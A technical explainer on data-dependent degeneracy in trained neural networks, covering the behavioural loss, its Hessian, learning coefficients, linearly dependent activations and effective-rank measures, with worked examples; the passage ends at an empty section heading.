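# Data-dependent sources of degeneracy in trained neural networks

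## Weights that can change without changing the output

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights step by step, usually by some form of gradient descent, to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. The weights of a trained network can usually move in many directions without changing any of its outputs, and a network with such free directions is called degenerate. Some of this freedom comes from the architecture, the fixed way the network's parts are connected, and exists whatever values the weights have, while the rest exists only because of what the trained network does on its data.

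The simplest architecture is a stack of fully connected layers. A layer's outputs on an input x form a vector f(x), the activations. The next layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights W to get its preactivations,

p(x) = W f(x), or coordinate by coordinate, p_i(x) = Σ_j W_ij f_j(x),

and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each p_i. A common choice is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each coordinate of a layer is a neuron. A ReLU neuron is on for an input if its preactivation is positive and off otherwise. Layers normally add a constant, the bias, to each preactivation as well. Appending one extra activation that always equals 1 turns the biases into another column of W, so they need no separate treatment.

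### Freedom on every input, and freedom on some inputs

Take a very small network with two inputs, one ReLU neuron and one output:

y = v · ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and v = 3.

On the input (3, 1) the preactivation is 5 and the output is 15. Doubling w₁ and w₂ and halving v raises the preactivation to 10 but leaves the output at 15. Multiplying w₁ and w₂ by any positive factor c and dividing v by c preserves the output on every input, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). This is a generic symmetry, a change of weights that preserves the outputs on every input because of the architecture. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many such symmetries. Rescaling gives one free direction for each hidden ReLU neuron. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have further symmetries in each attention head, a component that moves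 information between positions in a text. The head's output depends on its value matrix and output matrix only through their product, so inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them changes the weights but not the output. Swapping two neurons together with all their weights also preserves the function, but it moves the weights to a distant point in one jump, so it doesn't add a free direction.

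In a network that reads small images of handwritten digits, a corner pixel may be zero in every image of the dataset. The first layer multiplies that pixel by a weight, so the weight can take any value without changing the output on that dataset. If the first layer has 100 neurons, one such pixel leaves 100 weights free. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) encountered this in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* when they tried to measure the region of weights around a trained network that behave like it. Several pixels in their digits data were never used, so the region extended to infinity. They got a finite answer by measuring it under a Gaussian distribution over weights.

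If a corner pixel is blank in every image in a dataset, the weights connected to it can change without changing the network's output on that dataset. The same changes can affect the output for an image with ink in that corner. This is called data-dependent degeneracy, because the free directions exist only on a particular set of inputs. The weights connected to a blank pixel are free whatever the rest of the network does. Deeper in the network, the freedom also depends on the weights, since they determine what each layer receives.

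The small network above has a free direction of this more typical sort when the dataset consists of the two inputs (3, 1) and (0, 4). Adding t to w₁ and subtracting 3t from w₂ changes neither output, as long as t is above −1/3. On (3, 1), the two changes cancel, since 3t − 3t = 0. On (0, 4), the preactivation goes from −4 to −4 − 12t, which is still negative, so the neuron stays off and the output stays 0. If the dataset also includes (1, 1), the preactivation on that input goes from 1 to 1 − 2t and the output changes, so the data-dependent direction is gone, but the rescaling direction remains.

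Zhao and colleagues formally draw the same distinction, between symmetries that hold on all inputs and symmetries that hold on a fixed batch. Every symmetry of the first kind is also of the second. In their example, the batch is a single input and the network has two layers, with activations that are never all zero. One can multiply the first weight matrix by any invertible matrix and restore the output on that input by adjusting the second. Fewer inputs leave more freedom to change the weights. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because ReLU networks can also have "hidden" symmetries that hold on every input but only at particular weights. For example, a neuron computing ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero everywhere when a = b = 0, and also when a = 0 and b = −1, but no positive rescaling takes one setting to the other.

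### The behavioural loss and its Hessian

To count free directions one needs a measure of how much the outputs have changed. The training loss is a poor choice. Two networks can score the same while making their mistakes on different examples, so equal loss doesn't imply equal behaviour. And a network whose training stopped early need not sit at a minimum of the training loss, where the usual methods for studying flatness apply. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid both problems with what they call the behavioural loss. Write θ for all the weights of a network together, θ₀ for the weights it actually has, and y(x; θ) for its output vector. Over a dataset of n inputs,

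L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ_x ‖y(x; θ) − y(x; θ₀)‖².

This loss is used only for measurement, not for training. It is zero at θ₀ by construction, and zero at other weights only if their outputs match those at θ₀ on every input in the dataset. Scherlis and Belrose made a similar choice for similar reasons, but used KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) instead of squared distance.

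How does L_B grow for a small change δ in the weights? To first order, output k moves by g_k(x)·δ, where g_k(x) is the vector of derivatives of that output with respect to all the weights. Hence

L_B(θ₀ + δ) ≈ (1/n) Σ_x Σ_k (g_k(x)·δ)².

The Hessian H of a loss is the matrix of its second derivatives, and near a minimum the loss is approximately ½ δᵀHδ. Comparing the two expressions gives

H = (2/n) Σ_x Σ_k g_k(x) g_k(x)ᵀ.

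Second derivatives of the network do not appear in H because they are multiplied by the difference between the new and original outputs, which is zero at θ₀. (The Hessian of the training loss simplifies this way only if the network fits its data perfectly.) H is therefore a Gram matrix, an average over the data of the outer products of the vectors g_k(x) with themselves, up to a factor of 2. Bushnaq and colleagues leave out this factor, which does not affect which eigenvalues are zero. A sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so H has eigenvalue zero along δ exactly when g_k(x)·δ = 0 for every output and every input in the dataset. Moving along δ then leaves the outputs on the dataset unchanged to first order.

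The next step is to look inside g_k(x). A weight W_ij enters the network at one place, where it multiplies f_j(x) and contributes to p_i(x). Raise it by a small amount s, and p_i(x) rises by s·f_j(x), with all other preactivations in that layer unchanged. Whatever happens after that happens through p_i. Let J_i(x) be the derivative of an output with respect to p_i(x). Then by the chain rule

∂y/∂W_ij = J_i(x) f_j(x).

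If the network has several outputs, each has its own such equation, and the derivatives J_i form a matrix J(x), the Jacobian. A weight's influence on the output for a given input is the product of the activation of the unit it comes from and how strongly the unit it feeds into affects the output.

In the small network, the neuron is on for the input (3, 1). The derivative of the output with respect to the preactivation is therefore v = 3, and the formula gives derivatives of 3·3 = 9 and 3·1 = 3 with respect to w₁ and w₂. Raising w₁ by 0.1 does raise the output by 0.9, from 15 to 15.9. On (0, 4) the neuron is off, so J and both derivatives are zero. The derivative with respect to v is the neuron's activation, so the full gradient vectors on the two inputs are (9, 3, 5) and (0, 0, 0). These span one of three dimensions, so H has two zero eigenvalues. One corresponds to the data-dependent direction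 (1, −3, 0) and the other to rescaling, which for small changes is the direction (2, −1, −3). Adding the input (1, 1) adds the gradient (3, 3, 1), which is perpendicular to the rescaling direction but not to (1, −3, 0), so only one zero eigenvalue remains.

For a change ΔW to a whole weight matrix the identity reads even more simply: to first order, the outputs on input x move by

J(x) ΔW f(x).

A change to one layer's weights has no first-order effect on the network's outputs over the dataset if and only if this product is zero for every x in the dataset. The right-hand factor describes the input to the weights, and the left-hand factor describes how the rest of the network responds to their output.

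In p(x) = W f(x), column j of W contains the weights that multiply activation f_j, and row i contains the weights that produce preactivation p_i. A blank pixel therefore leaves a column free to change, while a preactivation with no effect on the outputs leaves a row free. For directions that mix several neurons, the "column" of W along a unit vector u in activation space is Wu, and the "row" along a unit vector u in preactivation space is uᵀW. Bushnaq and colleagues swap the two terms, placing the weights freed by missing activation directions in rows and those freed by missing Jacobian directions in columns. Their formulas use W as here, so this is a slip in wording and the result is the same.

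### Counting effective parameters

Counting the Hessian's zero eigenvalues can overstate how freely the weights can move, because a zero eigenvalue is necessary for a free direction but not sufficient. For the linear network y = a·b·x with both weights starting at zero, the behavioural loss is a²b² times the average of x². All its second derivatives are zero at the origin, so the Hessian has two zero eigenvalues. Either weight can move alone without changing the output, but moving both changes it.

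Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose parameters are not uniquely determined, measures this kind of degeneracy with the learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of weights near the original ones whose loss is below ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, possibly multiplied by a power of log(1/ε). A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so many nearly equivalent settings remain even when ε is small. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) works through two examples. For the loss w², the set is an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. For a²b² on a square, it is a cross-shaped region around the two axes with area of order √ε·log(1/ε), so λ is again 1/2. If the loss depended quadratically on each of the two parameters independently, λ would be 1.

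When the loss is locally a sum of squares, λ simply counts parameters. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, take a loss of the form c₁w₁² + … + c_m w_m², in which m parameters matter and the rest do not appear. The volume is then proportional to ε^(m/2) divided by the square root of c₁·…·c_m. The curvatures c affect only the constant in front, and the exponent is m/2. So for a network with N parameters of which N_free directions are free,

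λ = ½ (N − N_free).

On its two-input dataset, the small network has N = 3, N_free = 2 and λ = 1/2. Adding the third input changes these to N_free = 1 and λ = 1. In both cases, 2λ equals N − N_free, the number of parameters that affect the output on the dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define the effective parameter count as twice the learning coefficient of the behavioural loss. This coefficient is never smaller than the one for the training loss, because matching the network's outputs is a stricter condition than matching its training loss.

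Outside the quadratic case, 2λ need not be a whole number. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, studies networks whose nonlinearity is a power. With a squared nonlinearity, the simplest such network is y = b·a²·x². For any nonzero function this network can compute, λ = 1/2, so the effective parameter count is 1. For the zero function, λ = 1/4 and the count is 1/2. Graziani also proves more generally that if the derivative of the map from parameters to functions has maximal rank at every parameter setting that computes a given function, λ is exactly half that rank. If the rank drops at one of these settings, λ can fall below the usual value, and in architectures whose only continuous freedom is generic, a drop at a non-degenerate interior point always lowers it. Half the rank of the Hessian at that point is still a lower bound on λ there.

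Exact coefficients are otherwise rare. The textbook formula for the volume of a quadratic bowl divides by the square root of the determinant of H, so it fails at a degenerate minimum, where the determinant is zero. The only known exact method uses resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) note in *From Global to Local* that this is intractable in general. They use deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers without nonlinearities, as a test case because their exact coefficients are known.

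The link between λ and learning is precise for Bayesian statistics and much less so for ordinary training. A Bayesian learner averages over all weights in proportion to how well they explain the data. When Bayesian models are compared, the familiar complexity penalty of ½ log n per parameter becomes a total of λ log n for a degenerate model, where n is the number of examples. According to Murfet and colleagues, the learner's average error on new data is about λ/n. Gradient descent is a different procedure, and according to Levine it is an open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions it finds. The parameter count doesn't depend on the answer, because it describes the weights regardless of how training reached them.

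### Why the count needs a noise scale

Strictly, λ describes the limit as ε goes to zero, where even a weight's most trivial effect counts. Real networks have many such effects. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a small transformer trained on modular addition whose loss improves when some of its parts are deleted. Those parts change the outputs slightly, so an exact count would include their parameters, even though for most purposes they are leftovers of unfinished training.

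The remedy is to stop at a chosen ε, the noise scale, below which two networks count as computing the same function. The learning coefficient at that scale is the slope of log V(ε) against log ε, written λ(ε), and the effective parameter count becomes N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε), with the subscript marking the behavioural loss. A one-weight example in the same paper shows how much the choice can matter. Let the loss be

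L(w) = c²w² + w⁴, with c small.

The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. If ε is far above c⁴, the quartic term sets the boundary of the tolerated interval at about ±ε^(1/4). The volume is about 2ε^(1/4) and the coefficient is 1/4. If ε is far below c⁴, the quadratic term sets the boundary at ±√ε/c, the volume is 2√ε/c, and the coefficient is 1/2. In between it changes smoothly. Writing w for the edge of the interval, one can differentiate and find

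λ(ε) = (c² + w²) / (2c² + 4w²),

which equals 1/3 at w = c. The paper prints the crossover as c^(1/4) instead of c⁴, and the difference is large. For c = 0.1 the true crossover lies near 0.0001 and the misprinted one near 0.56. At ε = 0.01, well below the misprinted value, the formula gives 0.26, still close to 1/4.

So the same weight counts as half a parameter at a coarse scale and as a whole one at a fine scale. In contrast, if the loss is purely quadratic, c²w², and w can range without limit, the coefficient is 1/2 at every ε, however small c is, because curvature affects only the constant in front of the volume. The direction stops counting only if the weight has a limited range. If w must stay between −1 and 1, every permitted value has a loss below ε once ε exceeds c², so the volume stops growing and the coefficient falls to zero. Calling a weak direction "effectively free" therefore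 assumes both a tolerance and a limit on how far the weight can reasonably move.

There is no agreed way to choose ε. Bushnaq and colleagues leave the choice open but suggest basing it on the research question. For example, someone comparing networks trained on one task from different random starting points might use the typical variance between them. Scherlis and Belrose also use a fixed tolerance, such as 0.01 nats of KL divergence, but estimate the volume itself rather than its exponent. Their measure therefore reflects how steep each direction is, which the exponent leaves out.

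### Where the three-source account came from

The same paper, published in May 2024 by a team mostly at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identifies three sources of data-dependent degeneracy: linearly dependent activations, low-rank Jacobians, and ReLU neurons that switch on and off together. The team works in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights and activations what algorithm it runs. Free parameters make this harder because two networks can have quite different weights and compute the same thing, and a weight's size doesn't show whether it has any effect. The team hoped that a description without these free parameters would be easier to understand, and conjectured that a complete one would need N_eff(ε) parameters. They did not expect the three sources to cover all the degeneracy in real networks and called them "merely a starting point".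 They also derived most of their formulas only for fully connected networks, and stated without a derivation that the results extend to transformers.

Attempts to apply this algebra have had mixed results. Apollo Research's *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tests a new coordinate system for activations, designed to discard directions that carry no variation or have no effect downstream. It made interactions between layers sparser in two toy networks. In the language model GPT-2 small, it did no better than a standard baseline, and the researchers found no interpretable features there. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) uses degeneracy differently, searching for directions in weight space that can be removed on some inputs but not on others.

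## How linearly dependent activations free weights

One way to make J(x) ΔW f(x), the first-order change in the outputs, zero is to make ΔW f(x) zero, so that the next layer receives exactly what it received before. Such a ΔW exists when the layer's activations are linearly dependent on the dataset, meaning that some fixed combination of them, with coefficients c_j that are not all zero, vanishes on every input:

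c·f(x) = Σ_j c_j f_j(x) = 0 for every x in the dataset.

Adding t times c to row i of W changes the preactivation p_i(x) by t·(c·f(x)), which is zero. We can do the same to each of the other rows, using a different multiple of c for each. If the next layer has d′ neurons, one dependence therefore frees d′ directions, and k independent dependences free k·d′.

This freedom is exact for any t, however large, because the preactivations are linear in W. The d′ multiples can all vary at once, so the free weights fill a flat d′-dimensional space rather than a cross like the zero set of a²b². These changes also preserve dependences elsewhere in the network, since every later layer still receives the same activations.

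The effective parameter count is therefore at least k·d′ lower than the nominal count N. This is because all weights within a distance of about √ε of the flat space have a behavioural loss of order ε or less, which sets a lower bound on the volume of low-loss weights. The effective count can be lower still, because weights elsewhere in the network may also be free to vary.

### Three activations and two neurons

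Take a layer with three activations where f₃ = f₁ + f₂ on every input in the dataset. The dependence is c = (1, 1, −1). A neuron in the next layer with the row (2, 0, 1) computes 2f₁ + f₃, which on this dataset equals 3f₁ + f₂, so the row (3, 1, 0) does the same job:

| Activations (f₁, f₂, f₃) | Row (2, 0, 1) | Row (3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 5 | 5 |
| (4, 0, 4) | 12 | 12 |
| (0, 5, 5) | 5 | 5 |

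The two rows differ by c. Adding 1,000c to the first row instead gives (1002, 1000, −999), which still produces 1002 + 2000 − 2997 = 5 on the first input. If the next layer has two neurons, it has six weights and two free directions, one for each neuron. Its outputs on the data depend only on four quantities, the coefficients of f₁ and f₂ in each neuron after substituting f₁ + f₂ for f₃. On an input with activations (1, 2, 4), which doesn't satisfy this dependence, the first row gives 6 and the second gives 5.

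The row (3, 1, 0) has no connection to the third neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues generalize this. They pick a set of independent neurons and write the others as linear combinations of them. They then adjust the chosen neurons' weights to make up for the others and set the others' weights to zero. Each dependence removes d′ connections this way without changing anything on the dataset. The choice of which neuron to disconnect is arbitrary, though. Subtracting 2c from (2, 0, 1) gives (0, −2, 3), which disconnects the first neuron instead. The weight from the second neuron is 0 in (2, 0, 1), 1 in (3, 1, 0) and −2 in (0, −2, 3), yet all three rows behave identically on the data.

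### The same argument in principal components

With hundreds of neurons one can't find dependences by eye. The standard tool is the Gram matrix of activations,

G = (1/n) Σ_x f(x) f(x)ᵀ.

For any unit vector u, the number uᵀGu is the average of (u·f(x))² over the data. It is zero only if u·f(x) is zero on every input, so the eigenvectors of G with eigenvalue zero are exactly the dependences. In the example above,

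G = ⅓ × [17, 2, 19; 2, 29, 31; 19, 31, 50],

with semicolons between rows, and multiplying it by (1, 1, −1) gives zero in each row: 17 + 2 − 19, 2 + 29 − 31 and 19 + 31 − 50.

The eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d of G form a new set of perpendicular axes for the layer, its principal components. Writing f(x) in these axes splits the preactivations into separate contributions:

p(x) = Σ_k (W u_k) (u_k·f(x)).

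The column W u_k contains d′ numbers. If the eigenvalue of u_k is zero, u_k·f(x) is always zero and the whole column is free. So a layer with d activations whose Gram matrix has rank r has d′·(d − r) free directions. In these coordinates, the rows (2, 0, 1), (3, 1, 0) and (0, −2, 3) differ only in their component along c. Their shared component perpendicular to c, (5/3, −1/3, 4/3), is also the shortest row that gives the same outputs.

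### Directions that are almost unused

Bushnaq and colleagues say that the Gram matrix of a real network never has eigenvalues of exactly zero. Blank pixels are an exception, but small eigenvalues are certainly the more common case. Let σ be the root-mean-square size of the activations along a unit direction u, that is, the square root of the average of (u·f(x))². If one weight in the column Wu moves by δ, its preactivation moves by δ·(u·f(x)), which has a root-mean-square size of |δ|σ. Suppose for simplicity that these preactivations are the network's outputs. The behavioural loss is then δ²σ², and it stays below the noise scale ε as long as

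|δ| < √ε / σ.

With ε = 0.0001, the weight can move by 1 if σ = 0.01, but by only 0.01 if σ = 1. If several weights in the column move at once, their squared errors add, so the bound applies to the length of the whole change. A hundred weights moving equally can each move by 0.1 when σ = 0.01. Deeper in a network, one must also divide by the sensitivity of the outputs to the preactivation, so √ε/σ is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

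From this, Bushnaq and colleagues derive the rule of thumb that a direction with σ below √ε lowers the effective parameter count by d′, just as an exact dependence would. They call σ an eigenvalue in this passage, but the eigenvalue of G is σ², so the cutoff for eigenvalues is ε. At ε = 0.0001, for example, someone who mistakenly counts every eigenvalue below √ε = 0.01 will include directions with σ close to 0.1, whose weights can move by only about 0.1.

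The rule also assumes that a move of about 1 is large for a weight. A purely quadratic direction stops counting only if the weights' range is limited, and this assumption sets the limit. A fixed limit is a problem because rescaling a ReLU neuron changes σ without changing the function. If we divide a neuron's incoming weights by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100, its activation becomes a hundred times smaller and its outgoing weights can move a hundred times further. But those weights are also a hundred times larger, so they can move no further relative to their size. A sensible cutoff therefore has to compare √ε/σ with the typical size of the weights. Exact dependences don't have this problem, since rescaling never changes the rank of G.

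Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, examine weak directions in a ReLU network trained to classify the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The network has 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 neurons and ten outputs. They rescaled the inputs so that 100 directions had a variance of one and the other 2,972 had much less. They then removed the ReLUs to get a linear comparison model and counted its flat directions, treating the low-variance input directions as zero. The linear model's architecture accounts for 383,232 of the flat directions, and the low-variance inputs account for only 26,748.

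The rule above predicts far more free directions, 2,972 × 128 = 380,416, because each weak direction feeds 128 neurons. The two figures are compatible because Kühn and Rosenow had already attributed most of these directions to the architecture. Without ReLUs, the 128 neurons can affect the predictions in only nine independent ways. (There are ten outputs, but adding the same amount to all of them changes no predicted probability.) For each weak direction, 119 of the 128 free directions would therefore be free on any input. The remaining nine for each of the 2,972 weak directions make 26,748.

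Their test of the real network, with its ReLUs, supports the basic picture. The linear model predicts substantial curvature in 100 × 9 = 900 directions. Apart from nine outliers, the 900 steepest directions of the ReLU network's Hessian had almost no overlap with the predicted flat ones, and the less steep directions lay almost entirely among the flat ones. With the original input variances, the boundary blurred, as expected when σ falls off gradually without a clear cutoff.

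### What the bias changes

The constant activation that carries the biases, f₀ = 1, creates additional linear dependences. If neuron j's activation is 5 on every input, then f_j − 5f₀ = 0, even if f_j is not a linear combination of the other neurons' activations. For each neuron in the next layer, raising the weight from neuron j by t and lowering the bias by 5t therefore has no effect. In general, when there are biases, a linear combination of activations that is constant across inputs, even if it isn't zero, frees a direction for each neuron in the next layer.

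Principal component analysis (PCA) usually subtracts the mean of each activation first and then uses the covariance matrix C = G − mmᵀ, where m is the vector of means. C has a zero eigenvalue when some linear combination of the activations is constant over the data, while the uncentred matrix G has one only when some combination is always zero. For example, if a layer has one activation that varies and another that always equals 5, C has a zero eigenvalue but G, computed without f₀, does not.

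For exact dependences, the centred and uncentred counts differ by at most one, because subtracting mmᵀ can lower the rank by at most one. That one dependence still gives d′ free directions. If the next layer has biases, the centred count is correct, and an uncentred Gram matrix that includes f₀, which Bushnaq and colleagues use, gives the same count. If the next layer has no biases, the uncentred matrix without f₀ gives the correct count, and centred PCA may report one dependence too many.

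When the dependences are only approximate, the choice between centred and uncentred PCA can matter much more. Suppose the mean activation vector has length 10 and the variation around it has a total variance of 1. In uncentred PCA, the direction of the mean alone accounts for at least 99% of the total, so a researcher who keeps enough components to reach 99% will conclude that the layer is one-dimensional. Centred PCA on the same data might need hundreds of components. The mean also affects how far a weight can move. For an activation with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.01, at ε = 0.0001, the outgoing weight can move by only 0.002 on its own, but by 1 if the bias moves by −5 to compensate.

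### Where dependence comes from

The most obvious source of linear dependence is the input features. A pixel may be constant because it is blank in every image, and two columns of a table may record the same length in metres and in feet. If a categorical feature is encoded as one indicator per category, the indicators always sum to 1, so they are linearly dependent once the layer has a bias. A small dataset also creates dependences. The activation vectors from n examples span at most n dimensions, so a layer of 1,000 neurons has at least 900 linear dependences on a dataset of 100 examples, whatever it has learned.

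A low-rank weight matrix in an earlier layer makes the preactivations after it linearly dependent. If no nonlinearity follows, the activations have the same linear dependence. This is why, in the deep linear networks of Hitchcock and Hoogland, the amount of degeneracy varies with the pattern of ranks across the layers, even between weight settings that compute the same function. A ReLU usually destroys such a dependence. For example, the preactivations z and −z sum to zero, but ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) is |z|. The dependence survives if all the neurons involved are on for every input in the dataset, because the ReLU then leaves their preactivations unchanged.

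Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, go further and say that linear dependence between neurons can be exact only in linear networks, and approximate otherwise. As a general statement this is too strong. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the six neurons with preactivations ±z₁, ±z₂ and ±(z₁ + z₂) satisfy

[ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(−z₁)] + [ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(−z₂)] − [ReLU(z₁ + z₂) − ReLU(−z₁ − z₂)] = 0

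on every possible input, although no two of them are copies of each other. It does take a special arrangement of weights, and one wouldn't expect random weights to produce it.

The simplest linear dependence in a nonlinear network is between two identical neurons. If two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights, their activations are always equal, and the next layer depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. Outgoing weights of 2 and 3 have the same effect as 5 and 0, or 100 and −95. Orhan and Pitkow call this an overlap singularity, following earlier work on small networks by Amari, Wei and others. For ReLU neurons, the incoming weights need only be proportional, with a positive factor, for the outgoing weights to trade off in the same way. This freedom holds on every input, but only when the incoming weights match or are proportional in this way. Skip connections, which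 add a layer's input directly to its output, remove this freedom because they add a separate value to each neuron, so neurons with the same incoming weights still differ.

Orhan and Pitkow also found that near-copies and flatness occur together in practice. They trained 100 deep networks without skip connections on the same image task, varying only the random starting points and the order of the data. Compared with the ten networks that learned best, the ten that learned worst had more similar incoming weights within each layer, more linearly dependent activations and a larger estimated share of near-zero Hessian eigenvalues. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show how much of the flatness the dependence caused.

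Neurons that are on for the same inputs can be linearly dependent without being near-copies of each other. In *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020) study networks with one input number x and one hidden layer. They find that, at points where the gradient of the loss is zero, a main cause of zero Hessian eigenvalues is several neurons being on for the same inputs. Each of these neurons computes wx + b, with its own w and b, on those inputs and outputs zero on the rest, so their activations span at most two dimensions and any three are linearly dependent. For instance, x + 1 is the average of x and x + 2. A neuron that is off on the whole dataset is a more extreme case, since its activation is always zero and is therefore linearly dependent by itself.

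Some linear dependences come from the architecture rather than from what the network has learned. Layer normalisation, which many transformers use, subtracts the layer's mean from each activation, so the results sum to zero on every input. The learned scale and shift that usually follow change the coefficients of this dependence but don't remove it, provided the next layer has biases. In GPT-2 small, where 768 normalised activations feed 3,072 neurons in each feedforward block, this frees 3,072 weight directions per block for any weights and any data. Because this symmetry is generic, one has to subtract these directions before attributing missing dimensions to training. Normalisation that only divides by the root-mean-square size of the activations doesn't have this effect, because fixing a vector's length imposes no linear relation on its components.

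### When the dependence holds only where a neuron is on

So far the dependence has had to hold on every input. For a single ReLU neuron, it only has to hold on inputs where the neuron is on, because small weight changes leave the neuron's output at zero on inputs where it is off. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) prove a result of this kind for all possible inputs, not just a dataset, in Proposition 5.1 of *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*.

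Consider a neuron that receives the activations f and computes ReLU(A(f)), with A(f) = w·f + b. Let H be the hyperplane where A is zero, that is, the boundary between on and off. The proposition has three conditions:

- all activation vectors the layer can produce on which A is zero or positive lie in some hyperplane S;
- S and H are in general position, so they cross and don't coincide or run parallel;
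- the set of activation vectors the layer can produce contains no infinite ray parallel to H.

Then there is a continuous family of different hyperplanes H_t, each of which defines a neuron with exactly the same output on every input.

The proof tilts the boundary around the place where it meets S. Let o be a vector perpendicular to S and s a point where S and H cross, and define

A_t(f) = A(f) + t·o·(f − s).

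For f in S, the added term is zero, so A_t equals A for every t. This is the familiar dependence with a bias: the weights change by t·o and the bias by −t·o·s. For f outside S, the first condition implies that A is negative, so the neuron is off. The added term may increase A, but the result stays negative if t is small enough. The third condition rules out activation vectors that go to infinity while staying near the boundary, where even a tiny t could switch the neuron on.

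If S contains the layer's whole image, t can be arbitrarily large. If S contains only the part of the image where the neuron is on, the proposition guarantees this freedom only for small t. For example, the earlier row (2, 0, 1), now with a bias of −4, has preactivations 1, 8 and −1 on the activations (1, 2, 3), (4, 0, 4) and (0, 1, 3). The third input violates f₃ = f₁ + f₂, but the neuron is off there. Adding t·(1, 1, −1) to the row doesn't change the first two preactivations and changes the third to −1 − 2t, so the output is unchanged as long as t is above −1/2. A count based on the Gram matrix of the whole layer would not include this direction, because the three activation vectors are linearly independent, even with the constant activation left out.

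Networks need not have this freedom. Grigsby and colleagues also prove that if no layer is narrower than the input, there is a positive-volume set of weights for which the only symmetries are rescaling and reordering neurons. To see how often random weights fall outside such sets, they estimated the functional dimension, or the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function, for thousands of untrained networks. It reached the maximum possible value in 66% of networks with four layers of width 15 and 5% of those with six layers.

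In architectures where many networks reached the maximum, the others tended to fall short of it by multiples of the layer width. A neuron that is always off should create a shortfall of about twice the width, and two neurons in adjacent layers that are never on together should create a shortfall of one, so neither explains the pattern. A single linear dependence among activations removes one direction per neuron in the next layer, which fits the observed multiples. Grigsby and colleagues name this as one possible cause and a later ReLU erasing distinctions made by earlier layers as another, but they did not determine which was at work.

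## How often activations are linearly dependent in trained networks

Researchers use the word "dimension" for three different properties of a layer's activations. The exact rank is the number of non-zero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. The effective rank is the number of directions that matter at a stated tolerance. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate an activation vector on the possibly curved surface that contains all of them. When the exact rank is low, the weights that act on these activations can change in some directions without changing the outputs on the data. When only the effective rank is low, such changes have a small effect on the outputs. A low intrinsic dimension alone does not make either kind of change possible.

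Suppose a layer's three activations on an input are (t, t², t³), where t is some property of the input. These vectors lie on a curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. But a nonzero polynomial c₀ + c₁t + c₂t² + c₃t³ has at most three zeros, so if the data include at least four different values of t, the activations are linearly independent. Their rank is then 3, and linear dependence gives the next layer no free weights, even if it has a bias.

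*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) compares the two kinds of measurement in seven language models. It applies them to the residual stream, the vector that every block of a transformer reads from and adds to. In five of the models, the stream's local dimension falls with depth, while its effective rank over the whole dataset rises. In those models, a count of free weights based on local dimension would therefore increase with depth, while a count based on effective rank would decrease.

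### One spectrum, several answers

Effective rank can be measured in several ways, which give very different values. Suppose a layer has ten activations whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues 64, 16, 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. These sum to 100, so each is also a percentage of the total variance.

| Measure | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | Number of non-zero eigenvalues | 10 |
| 90% variance threshold | Fewest directions holding 90% of the variance | 5 |
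| 99% variance threshold | Fewest directions holding 99% of the variance | 9 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλ)² / Σλ² | 2.3 |
| Entropy rank, from variances | exp(−Σ p log p), with p = λ / Σλ | 3.6 |
| Entropy rank, from singular values | The same, with p = √λ / Σ√λ | 7.6 |

The participation ratio here is 100² / 4,420. For k equal eigenvalues it is exactly k, so *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that reproduce the same spectrum. Squaring the eigenvalues makes the large ones dominate. The entropy rank also equals k for k equal eigenvalues, but it gives small ones more weight. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) treats the two as members of one family and notes that the entropy rank is at least as large as the participation ratio when both are computed from variances. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026)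 points out that the gap tends to be large when there is a long tail of weak directions. Some researchers compute the entropy from singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations rather than variances. This gives a still higher entropy rank because taking square roots evens out the spectrum.

The participation ratio and the entropy rank can differ greatly in real networks. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained small LLaMA-style language models on web text and measured the activations inside the MLP, the feedforward part of each transformer block. In a model with 250 million parameters and 3,072 such activations per layer, the participation ratio was 29, about 1% of the layer's dimensions, while the entropy rank, computed from variances, was 717, about 23%.

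A more basic problem is that most of these measures depend only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. Multiplying the largest eigenvalue in the ten-direction example by 100, with the others unchanged, lowers the entropy rank from singular values from 7.6 to 2.2, yet no direction has become weaker and no weight has become freer. Whether a weight can move depends on the size of σ along its direction compared with √ε, and neither the participation ratio nor the entropy rank contains ε. Counting free weights therefore requires an absolute cutoff or a direct test of what happens when the weak directions are removed.

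### Image data and image classifiers

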